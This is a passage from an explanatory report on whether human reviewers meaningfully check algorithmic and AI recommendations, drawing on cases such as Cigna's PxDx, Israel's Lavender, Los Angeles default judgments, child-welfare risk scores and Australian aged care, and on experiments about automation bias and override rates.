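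In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation of 1.2-second reviews and denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using PxDx to help determine whether certain services were medically necessary. By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the policyholders to ask to represent everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

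### Targeting recommendations in Gaza

Under the law of war's proportionality rule, commanders must not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. To judge this, they need to know whether the target is lawful and who else is likely to be there.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), Lavender, a tool that the Israeli military has used in Gaza, rates people by their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups. The journalist Yuval Abraham's account, extracted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), reports that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the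 target was male.

Sources also said that the military approved extensive use of Lavender after a random sample suggested it was 90% accurate, Ynetnews reports. At that rate, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people it marked would be marked wrongly. Checking all 10,000 for twenty seconds each would take about 56 hours. But the check described would find an error only if the person was a woman, so it would miss nearly every man Lavender had mistaken for a fighter. Spending a few more seconds on the same check would make little difference.

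The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account. It said it has no AI system that identifies terrorists, and that the tool is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

The two sides also disagree about proportionality. According to Fortune (2024), Abraham's article said the military had decided to accept as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. If so, the military had settled a question in advance that depends on the particular target and place. The IDF said its procedures require it to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, and that it doesn't make these assessments by category.

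The IDF's reply describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did, so officers could have spent 20 seconds on a target even with those rules in place. The reply doesn't give a review time. There was pressure to move quickly. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites a report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

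RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, concludes from the available evidence that the tools served speed more than accuracy. It also warns that outsiders can't fully verify the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. The 20-second figure therefore remains one anonymous source's account rather than a measured average.

### Four minutes in Los Angeles

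Reviewers can be short of time even when no software is involved. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check the company's evidence.

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends up to 30,000 default judgment requests a year to its staff. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) divide the weekly hours of the court's research attorneys by their weekly cases and estimate that they spend about four minutes on each request. In that time, the attorneys have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average about 55 pages in the cases the researchers studied.

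The researchers had law students check 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys old debts. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% it should have required corrections first. If 4% is typical, the court wrongly grants more than a thousand of these judgments a year.

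The students averaged 14.1 minutes per case, so the gap between them and the court's staff happens to be close to the gap between 15 and 3.75 minutes in the invented office. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours a year, compared with 7,050 hours at 14.1 minutes each. Experienced attorneys would probably need less time than students, so the court might not need all the extra hours.

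The audit can't measure what share of bad requests the attorneys catch, because it included only cases that ended in a judgment. It also doesn't prove that lack of time caused the errors. But the court's judges and attorneys helped the researchers write the audit guidelines and design an AI assistant, which the researchers then tested in an experiment.

This court comes closest of the three cases to the situation Naito describes, because it can't decide how many lawsuits debt buyers file. Cigna chose which procedures to put on its list, and the Israeli military chose how widely to use its tools. Worledge and colleagues warn that the number of lawsuits may keep rising as debt buyers use AI to file more.

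### Visas, benefits and border checks

Figures on human oversight don't necessarily measure how long people spend on each case. The ICO cites a British government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% said they do so significantly. An organisation could truthfully say it checks every output while spending only seconds on each.

For border checks, the number of cases gives at least some idea of the workload. German staff reviewed 207,409 passenger matches in 2024, which would take about 52,000 hours at 15 minutes each, or about 14,000 hours at four minutes each. Calculating the actual average would require knowing how many hours the staff spent on them.

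British central government departments already have to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. By November 2025 the register of these tools listed more than 100 systems, including tools for scoring risk in Universal Credit claims. If each entry also gave the monthly number of cases and the hours available to review them, a claimant could calculate the average time available per case without going to court.

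## What do experiments show about people checking machine output?

The estimate that missed errors would rise nearly tenfold in the invented benefits office depended on an assumed link between time and errors caught. Controlled experiments can test such assumptions because researchers know which recommendations are wrong and can change one condition at a time.

### Large errors and small ones

In an experiment in autumn 2021, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found that reviewers had a harder time catching large mistakes than small ones. According to their summary, *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs, 292 students at ETH, a Swiss technical university, predicted other people's results in a maths test from short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. Both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and the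 researchers picked human estimates that closely matched the model's.

Students who could adjust the model's estimates were 7 percentage points more likely to choose the model than students who had to accept them unchanged. But their adjustments tended to make the predictions worse. They were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to change the estimate by less.

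A likely reason is that the students had little to check the estimate against. A student might infer from a profile that someone is good at maths, but not that they did unusually badly in the test. The officer who compared "refuse: income above limit" with the payroll record had much the same problem.

### Default judgments with and without AI

A more recent experiment gave reviewers the evidence they needed. Worledge and colleagues, who audited the Los Angeles debt cases, also tested their AI assistant. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes on real case files and randomly split them into two groups in separate rooms. Each student had up to 10 minutes for each of 12 cases to decide whether the request met seven legal requirements. One group had the case files and a checklist. The other also saw a recommendation on each requirement from the assistant, which used the language model GPT-4.1.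 Each recommendation came with a short explanation and quotations linked to the relevant pages.

On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and spent 12.8 seconds (about 26%) less on it.

Accuracy can mislead here because most requests met most of the requirements. The table therefore includes an imaginary reviewer who marks everything "satisfied" without opening a file. The table covers 204 case reviews from each group. The number of defects found is the published detection rate multiplied by the number of defects.

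| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy if everything is marked "satisfied" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of last payment proven, and claim not too old | 32 | 29 | 31 | 78% | 88% | 84% |
| Debtor's last known address proven | 19 | 13 | 12 | 85% | 92% | 91% |
| Amount requested no higher than in the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
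| Balance proven for when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| Every later owner of the debt proven | 6 | 3 | 3 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt shown | 0 | – | – | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Valid sworn declaration included | 0 | – | – | 97% | 99% | 100% |

Students without the assistant found 67 of the 89 defects (75%), and students with it found 75 (84%). The imaginary reviewer would have found no defects but would still have been correct about 94% of the time, the same as the average for students with the assistant and higher than the 88% for students without it.

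The unaided students scored lower mainly because they raised about 144 false alarms, compared with about 76 among the aided students. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from objecting to fewer sound requests. This helps a court that wants to avoid needless delays, but a debtor would care more about the defects that should have prevented any judgment. Unaided students caught 8 of those 11 defects, and aided students caught 9.

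The timeout rule affects both measures. If a student hadn't finished after 10 minutes, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, although nobody had checked them. The student got credit for a correct answer when a requirement was in fact satisfied, and appeared to have missed a defect when it wasn't. Since about 94% of the requirements were satisfied, running out of time would usually raise a student's accuracy and could only lower their detection rate.

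The unaided students probably ran out of time more often because they were slower. If they did, the rule exaggerated how much the assistant helped students find defects and understated how much it improved their accuracy. The effect may have been small, because the reported saving implies that unaided students needed about 49 seconds per requirement, or just under six minutes for all seven. In a working office, the same rule would mean approving requests that nobody had considered, which would not qualify as human involvement under Britain's draft guidance.

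Students using the assistant were also more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three percentage points, although the researchers did not show that these differences were statistically significant. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had judged correctly, but on balance they gained from its advice.

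### Less time

Everyone in the Los Angeles experiment had the same time limit, so it can't show the effect of a shorter one. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people puzzles adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. One group had 30 seconds per puzzle and the other had unlimited time. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

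| Result | Unlimited time | 30 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed correct advice after opening the chatbot | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening the chatbot | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct answers by regular chatbot users when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Correct answers by regular chatbot users when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

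Time pressure clearly made people less accurate, but it didn't make them follow wrong advice more often. Even with no time limit, they followed wrong advice about three-quarters of the time. This result supports treating nominal review and automation bias as separate problems.

Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, which does the sum while the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

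The timeout rule matters here too, but in the opposite direction. Shaw and Nave counted an unanswered puzzle as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy may come from people who were still thinking after 30 seconds. Results from two time limits also can't show how accuracy changes between them, which an office would need to know to choose between four minutes and 15.

Pathologists, specialists in examining tissue, may react somewhat differently to time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI improved their performance overall and seemed to soften the effect of a time limit. But time pressure also appeared to make automation bias more severe, with performance falling further than the time limit alone would explain. The researchers caution that their simulation of time pressure may have influenced some of their findings.

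Many researchers consider it settled that people rely on tools more when they are rushed. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven earlier studies for this and uses it to test a new measure of reliance on AI. Forty people built web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers assumed that time pressure increases reliance, and reasoned that a valid measure should therefore give the one-hour group higher scores. Because of that assumption, the experiment isn't independent evidence for the effect. Shaw and Nave's results suggest some caution, because their participants opened the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles with time pressure and 53.9% without.

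### More cases and rarer errors

Researchers have paid less attention to how many cases people must check than to how much time they have. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers graded by an AI, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline cases. These were design workshops without a comparison group, so they can't show whether either approach catches more errors.

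The evidence on rare errors is also thin. In the Los Angeles experiment, students caught only three of the six defects in debt ownership, with or without AI, but at least 29 of the 32 defects concerning the last payment. Rarity may have made students less watchful, but Worledge and colleagues note that checking ownership takes more reasoning. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to plant the same defect in 3% of one group's cases and 16% of another's.

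Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports a theoretical argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate careful oversight as AI becomes more reliable. In the invented benefits office, for example, 5% of recommendations are wrong and each case takes 15 minutes to check, so an officer who catches every error finds one about every five hours. If better software cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the same officer finds one about every 50 hours. A bonus for each error found would then have to be ten times as large to pay the same for an hour's work.

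Money and feedback did help in another of Shaw and Nave's experiments. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither payment nor feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92.2% against 87.6%. So they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

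A benefits office would struggle to reproduce this. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so feedback soon gave participants plenty of evidence against it. An officer who wrongly confirms a refusal may not find out until the claimant appeals months later, and may never find out. The experiment also combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which made the difference.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

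Having reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's answer might reduce automation bias, but they may then resist correct suggestions. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their initial assessments, whether or not the AI was right. The researchers concluded that automation bias was not the main problem in their study.

A first judgement can therefore protect a reviewer from bad advice, but it can also stop them from taking good advice. Suppose an officer working alone judges 80% of claims correctly and the software gets 95% right. If the officer always sticks to their first view, 20% of the decisions will be wrong, compared with 5% if the software had decided. The officer has exercised independent judgement every time, but the arrangement has failed as an accuracy check. Its value depends on whether the officer looks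 at the file again when they disagree with the software.

Asking people for a reason may be enough to interrupt automatic agreement. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2026 Annual Conference Report* (2026) describes work by Renée Richardson Gosline's group in which asking people to state their own rationale before acting changed their behaviour without slowing them down much. The small delay is encouraging for a busy office, but the change in behaviour isn't necessarily an improvement.

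### Recommendations with reasons

A field experiment suggests that explaining a system's recommendations can make reviewers less likely to spot its mistakes, although lawmakers and regulators often want explanations to help reviewers spot them. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues from Harvard Business School and other institutions worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. They had 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screen 48 real entries to a competition on fair access to health care. The evaluators screened some entries without AI help. For others, they saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, either alone or with written reasons.

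Evaluators who saw a recommendation were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Reasons made no difference when the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds, but on matters of opinion evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Experts were just as susceptible as the others. The proportionality check is also partly a matter of opinion, so a fluent paragraph on why full recovery of an overpayment is reasonable might sway an officer who would have spotted a wrong payroll figure.

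The researchers reported different results about decision quality in two versions of their paper. The 2025 conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, covers 3,002 decisions and finds that evaluators did better with AI than without it, whether or not it gave reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version, which finds that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. With reasons, evaluators rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have let through. In both versions, reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but didn't make their decisions any better than recommendations alone did.

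The newer version attributes this to evaluators reading the AI's text instead of checking the entry themselves. The earlier working paper found some evidence of the reverse. Evaluators who clicked around more after the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially when the AI had given reasons. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the AI.

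Doctors may be vulnerable to persuasive explanations too. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and lay people judged images of skin lesions. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also got an explanation from a language model. The study suggests that adding an explanation sometimes does more harm than good.

Explanations seem more useful when they point to evidence the reviewer can check. The assistant in the Los Angeles experiment quoted the case file for this reason. Worledge and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment with 206 law students. AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Their own experiment didn't include a group that saw recommendations without quotations, so it can't show how much the quotations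 contributed.

### Discriminatory recommendations

Human oversight is also supposed to stop software from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

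The researchers randomly gave the professionals no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told the professionals which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as much as the fair one.

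They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The generic AI still changed the outcomes. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. Even weak reliance can have this effect. Suppose reviewers left to themselves choose the man in 45 of 100 pairs, and the software always recommends the man. If they follow it in 20 pairs and choose as before in the other 80, they will choose the man in 56. An organisation could therefore cite frequent disagreement with its software as proof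 of real review while still passing on the software's bias.

The professionals added their own biases, sometimes overriding the fair AI in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred. The fair AI also didn't reduce bias by nationality. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

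In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI that favoured candidates of particular races. The biased recommendations made people's choices less independent.

Reviewers who suspect discrimination may not correct the right cases. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which an AI predicted from biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. People overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" and "she" than when it highlighted words about the person's work. These extra overrides were no more accurate. A gendered word in an explanation is a reason to suspect the system is biased, but it doesn't show that a given prediction is wrong.

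A parole experiment had a better result. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness reduced bias in the decisions people made with AI advice. The researchers simulated the advice and the explanations to control the amount and direction of bias in the advice. They acknowledge that this limits how far the result applies to real systems. An agency could give its officers such explanations only if it had already measured the software's bias.

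### Novices, short sessions and no legal duty

Many of these participants were students or people recruited online, who might be easier to mislead than an experienced officer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on teaching decisions. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without giving reasons, the tutors also got it wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. Expertise helped only a little, and the difference was no longer significant when the AI added written reasons. Lane and colleagues found no benefit from expertise in their competition. An expert in the subject may still know little about how the software fails.

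The sessions were also short. The Los Angeles students reviewed 12 cases in one session, while each officer in the invented benefits office reviews 600 a month before the expansion and 2,400 after it. Participants in a four-hour experiment don't see the software be right 500 times in a row. Worledge and colleagues warn that over weeks or months, reviewers could come to rely on an assistant too much or too little.

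None of the participants had a legal duty to a real claimant. Such a duty might make reviewers more careful, but it might also make them more afraid to override the software. Real reviewers also have managers with targets, and the interviews with the HR and banking professionals suggest that an employer's wishes influence their decisions.

Experiments also tend to use tasks with a right answer, because otherwise researchers can't count mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, point out that experiments simplify the information real judges deal with. Judges may notice things that nobody recorded, such as remorse, and may weigh aims such as deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending. The experiments are therefore most informative about accuracy checks, and less so about whether an officer would ask about the claimant's rent or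 decide that €40 a month is fairer than €400 at once.

The Los Angeles students also had advantages that the court's attorneys lack, including more time and an explicit checklist. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although the researchers found serious defects in six. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study of the assistant at the court.

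## What do reviewers do in working offices?

Field studies of working offices can often show whether people followed the machine's recommendations, but less often whether they were right to, because nobody has marked in advance which ones were wrong.

### Recruiters and the low scorers

Many employers use recruitment tools that give each applicant a "fit" score, based on written answers or skills tests. When Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, questioned employers, most said these tools only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose by hand who went through to the next stage. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, however, the evidence indicated that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

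The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks each candidate green, amber or red. The manager's training says to review all the scores, but the manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. The manager had the same training and authority for every candidate, but reviewed some properly and others only nominally.

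For example, suppose a manager has five hours for 200 applications, of which 40 are green, 60 amber and 100 red. That averages a minute and a half per application, but the manager may divide the time very unevenly. Spending six minutes on each green application takes four hours. Reading 20 of the amber ones takes another 50 minutes, which leaves ten minutes for the red ones, or six seconds each.

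This is a sensible way to fill a vacancy if the scores are reasonably good, because the employer needs a few strong candidates rather than a correct decision about everyone. A benefits office can't work like this, since every eligible claimant is entitled to the money. The manager also sees only one kind of mistake the tool makes. A weak candidate with a green score will probably do badly at interview, but a strong candidate with a red score goes to work somewhere else, and the manager never finds out that the score was wrong.

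The ICO's findings describe a pattern but don't measure how common it is. The regulator also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

### Child welfare teams that kept their own view

Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, paid much less attention to their software. They meet in teams to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The software gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score.

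The teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each report, though some took one minute and others 40. They spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and nearly three on a first discussion. Teams with access to the score were told to open it only after this discussion.

The researchers found just two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the same child.

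Otherwise, the workers' reaction depended on how the score compared with the team's view. If the two matched, the workers moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question the score. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one worker called "useless". When a score clearly contradicted their view, they discussed what might be wrong with the software.

Some of the workers' reasons were good. The score was based on past records, so it couldn't reflect an injury described in the new report or a parent who had recently stopped taking medication. Other reasons came from a misunderstanding. Workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the software didn't use criminal records.

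The teams' independent judgement is hard to fault, because they studied each report and reached a view before they saw the score. The process was a weaker check on their own mistakes, because when they disagreed with the score, they re-examined the software more often than their own decision. Eiermann and colleagues didn't follow what happened to the children, so the transcripts can't show whether the workers were right. The 207 reports also include those discussed without a score, so we can't calculate a rate from the two changes. The workers had only recently received the software, and they knew that researchers were filming them.

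A larger trial suggests that a score can help people who don't simply follow it. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, randomly gave teams in another American county access to a similar tool for some of 4,681 cases. The teams could choose whether to consult it, and did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated the same overall share of reports in both groups.

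The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the tool helped them pay attention to what the score left out, such as changes in the family's circumstances, perhaps because they needed less effort to piece together the family's history. The improvement was concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, which they couldn't test directly because letting the tool decide was legally and practically impossible.

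In Northampton County, the score changed decisions more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals, in which supervisors received a score along with the usual case records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment.

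These two trials measured what happened to children, so they are better evidence of good decisions than how often people agreed with a score. Across many offices, the effects on decisions may be small. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) found, across 121 counties in eight states, that adopting risk-scoring tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by only about 1%. That figure doesn't show whether the children were safer, because confirmations can also fall when investigators miss abuse.

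### When the score was wrong in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides rare evidence about how workers respond to mistakes in a real system. In 2016 it introduced a screening tool to help hotline staff decide which calls about possible maltreatment to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused some inputs to be miscalculated, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. Researchers could compare the displayed scores with the correct ones, much as in an experiment.

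De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had not been told which scores were wrong, but they could look up the correct information about a family's history in other data systems, according to a summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*.

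This is encouraging, with two limits. Although staff were less likely to follow wrong scores, they may still have missed most of them. The fault also affected information that staff could see elsewhere. If the tool had given too much weight to correct information, the other data systems would not have revealed the mistake. The benefits officer who looked at the payroll record had this problem, because the figure was right and the software's rule for counting it was wrong.

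New staff may also stop disagreeing with the recommendations, or never start. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the risk scores than the decisions of senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely to send a case for investigation, even at the same score. The study doesn't establish which group decided better. But if the senior workers' knowledge was useful, an office with high staff turnover could lose it within a few years, even if its written procedure stayed the same.

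### Judges with other aims

American judges often depart from risk scores too. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the sentencing of people convicted of serious crimes in Virginia. The scores influenced the judges. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2019, defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. But judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and the researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

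The judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests they had aims other than the one the tool was designed for. For example, a young defendant may be more likely to reoffend, but a judge may think youth is a reason for leniency. Overriding a recommendation for that reason could make the prediction of reoffending worse without being a mistake, because the law lets the judge decide what the sentence is for.

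Other overrides are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges may respond to "noise", such as their own tiredness or a defendant's demeanour. They conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overrides improve or worsen these decisions.

Albright found that judges in Kentucky overrode recommendations for lenient bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. A count of overrides would record each of these decisions as a judge exercising discretion.

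Albright also looked at why recommendations change judges' decisions. The Kentucky judges could already see the algorithm's predictions before they received recommendations based on them, so the recommendations gave them no new information about risk. But Albright argues that a judge who releases someone who is then arrested again faces less blame if the system had recommended release, and more if the judge had ignored a recommendation to be strict. A judge could therefore follow a recommendation without agreeing with it.

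### Reading an override rate

Poland's former system for sorting unemployed people is a well-known case in which staff rarely changed a machine's result. An official at a public employment office interviewed each person using a computer and a set of fixed answers. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that one question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. Each entry scored between 0 and 8 points, and the total placed the person in one of three profiles, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and society. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. About 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

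By most accounts, officials very rarely changed the profile. This is concerning because, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, the system failed basic methodological standards. The data about people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis.

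To learn anything from an override rate, one needs to know roughly how often the machine is wrong. The invented benefits office receives 12,000 recommendations a month before its expansion, of which 5%, or 600, are wrong. If officers override 0.5%, they change 60. Even if all 60 changes are right, the officers have corrected one error in ten and let 540 through. In general:

highest possible detection rate = override rate ÷ error rate

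The result can't exceed 100%, and the true detection rate may be much lower. If only 20 of the 60 overrides were right, officers would have caught 20 errors and added 40, so the office would make 620 wrong decisions instead of the 600 it would have made by accepting every recommendation. But if only 0.5% of the recommendations were wrong, an override rate of 0.5% could mean that officers had caught every error.

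A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. Officers override 5% of recommendations, or 600 cases, in each of these three versions of the office. In the table, each claim is assumed to have two possible outcomes and one right answer.

| Version of the office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Sound ones overridden | Wrong decisions afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
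| Careful officers | 600 | 540 | 60 | 120 |
| Officers with poor judgement | 600 | 60 | 540 | 1,080 |
| Good judgement but bad software | 2,400 | 600 | 0 | 1,800 |

Under these assumptions, overriding recommendations reduces the number of wrong decisions only if more than half of the overrides are right. The office might reasonably accept a lower share of correct overrides if wrongly refusing a benefit does much more harm than wrongly paying it. The calculation works less well where the law allows more than one outcome.

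An office can find out more by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's answer. The sample has to include confirmed cases as well as overridden ones. Suppose the staff re-examine 200 of the 600 overridden cases and find that the officer was right in 150, then re-examine 400 of the 11,400 confirmed cases and find 12 errors. Scaled up to all 12,000 cases, these results imply that the officers corrected about 450 wrong recommendations and missed about 342, so the software was wrong in 6.6% of cases and the officers detected 57% of its errors. The officers also introduced about 150 errors, which leaves 492 wrong decisions instead of 792.

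These estimates are rough. The sample of confirmed cases contained only 12 errors, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 72%.

One override rate can also hide two different kinds of review. Suppose the recruiter in the earlier example turns down 20 of the 40 green candidates and rejects all 100 reds. If green means "interview" and red means "reject", the override rate is 14%, which looks like active review. But the rate is 50% for the greens and zero for the reds. An employer who wants to know whether low-scoring candidates get a real review has to calculate their override rate separately.

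Disagreements are also hard to count when the machine produces a risk score, because a score may not recommend anything. The Douglas County workers who saw a score of 12 had no recommendation to override. A researcher could treat every score above 10 as a recommendation to investigate and count disagreements, but the resulting rate would depend heavily on the cutoff.

### Assessors who cannot override

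In Australian aged care, the override rate is zero because the law gives assessors no power to override. An assessor gathers information about an older person's health and circumstances and enters it into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Fixed rules then assign one of eight levels of funding for ongoing help at home.

Assessors had expected to have more say. According to HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged-care news site, official guidance from May 2025 allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's result. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the government had already decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The change took effect on 1 November 2025.

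Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, published a report in October 2026. The Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably and recommended a law allowing officials to replace a clinically inappropriate result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department defends standardisation as a way to share limited funding consistently and fairly. A Senate committee has also called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the tool, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

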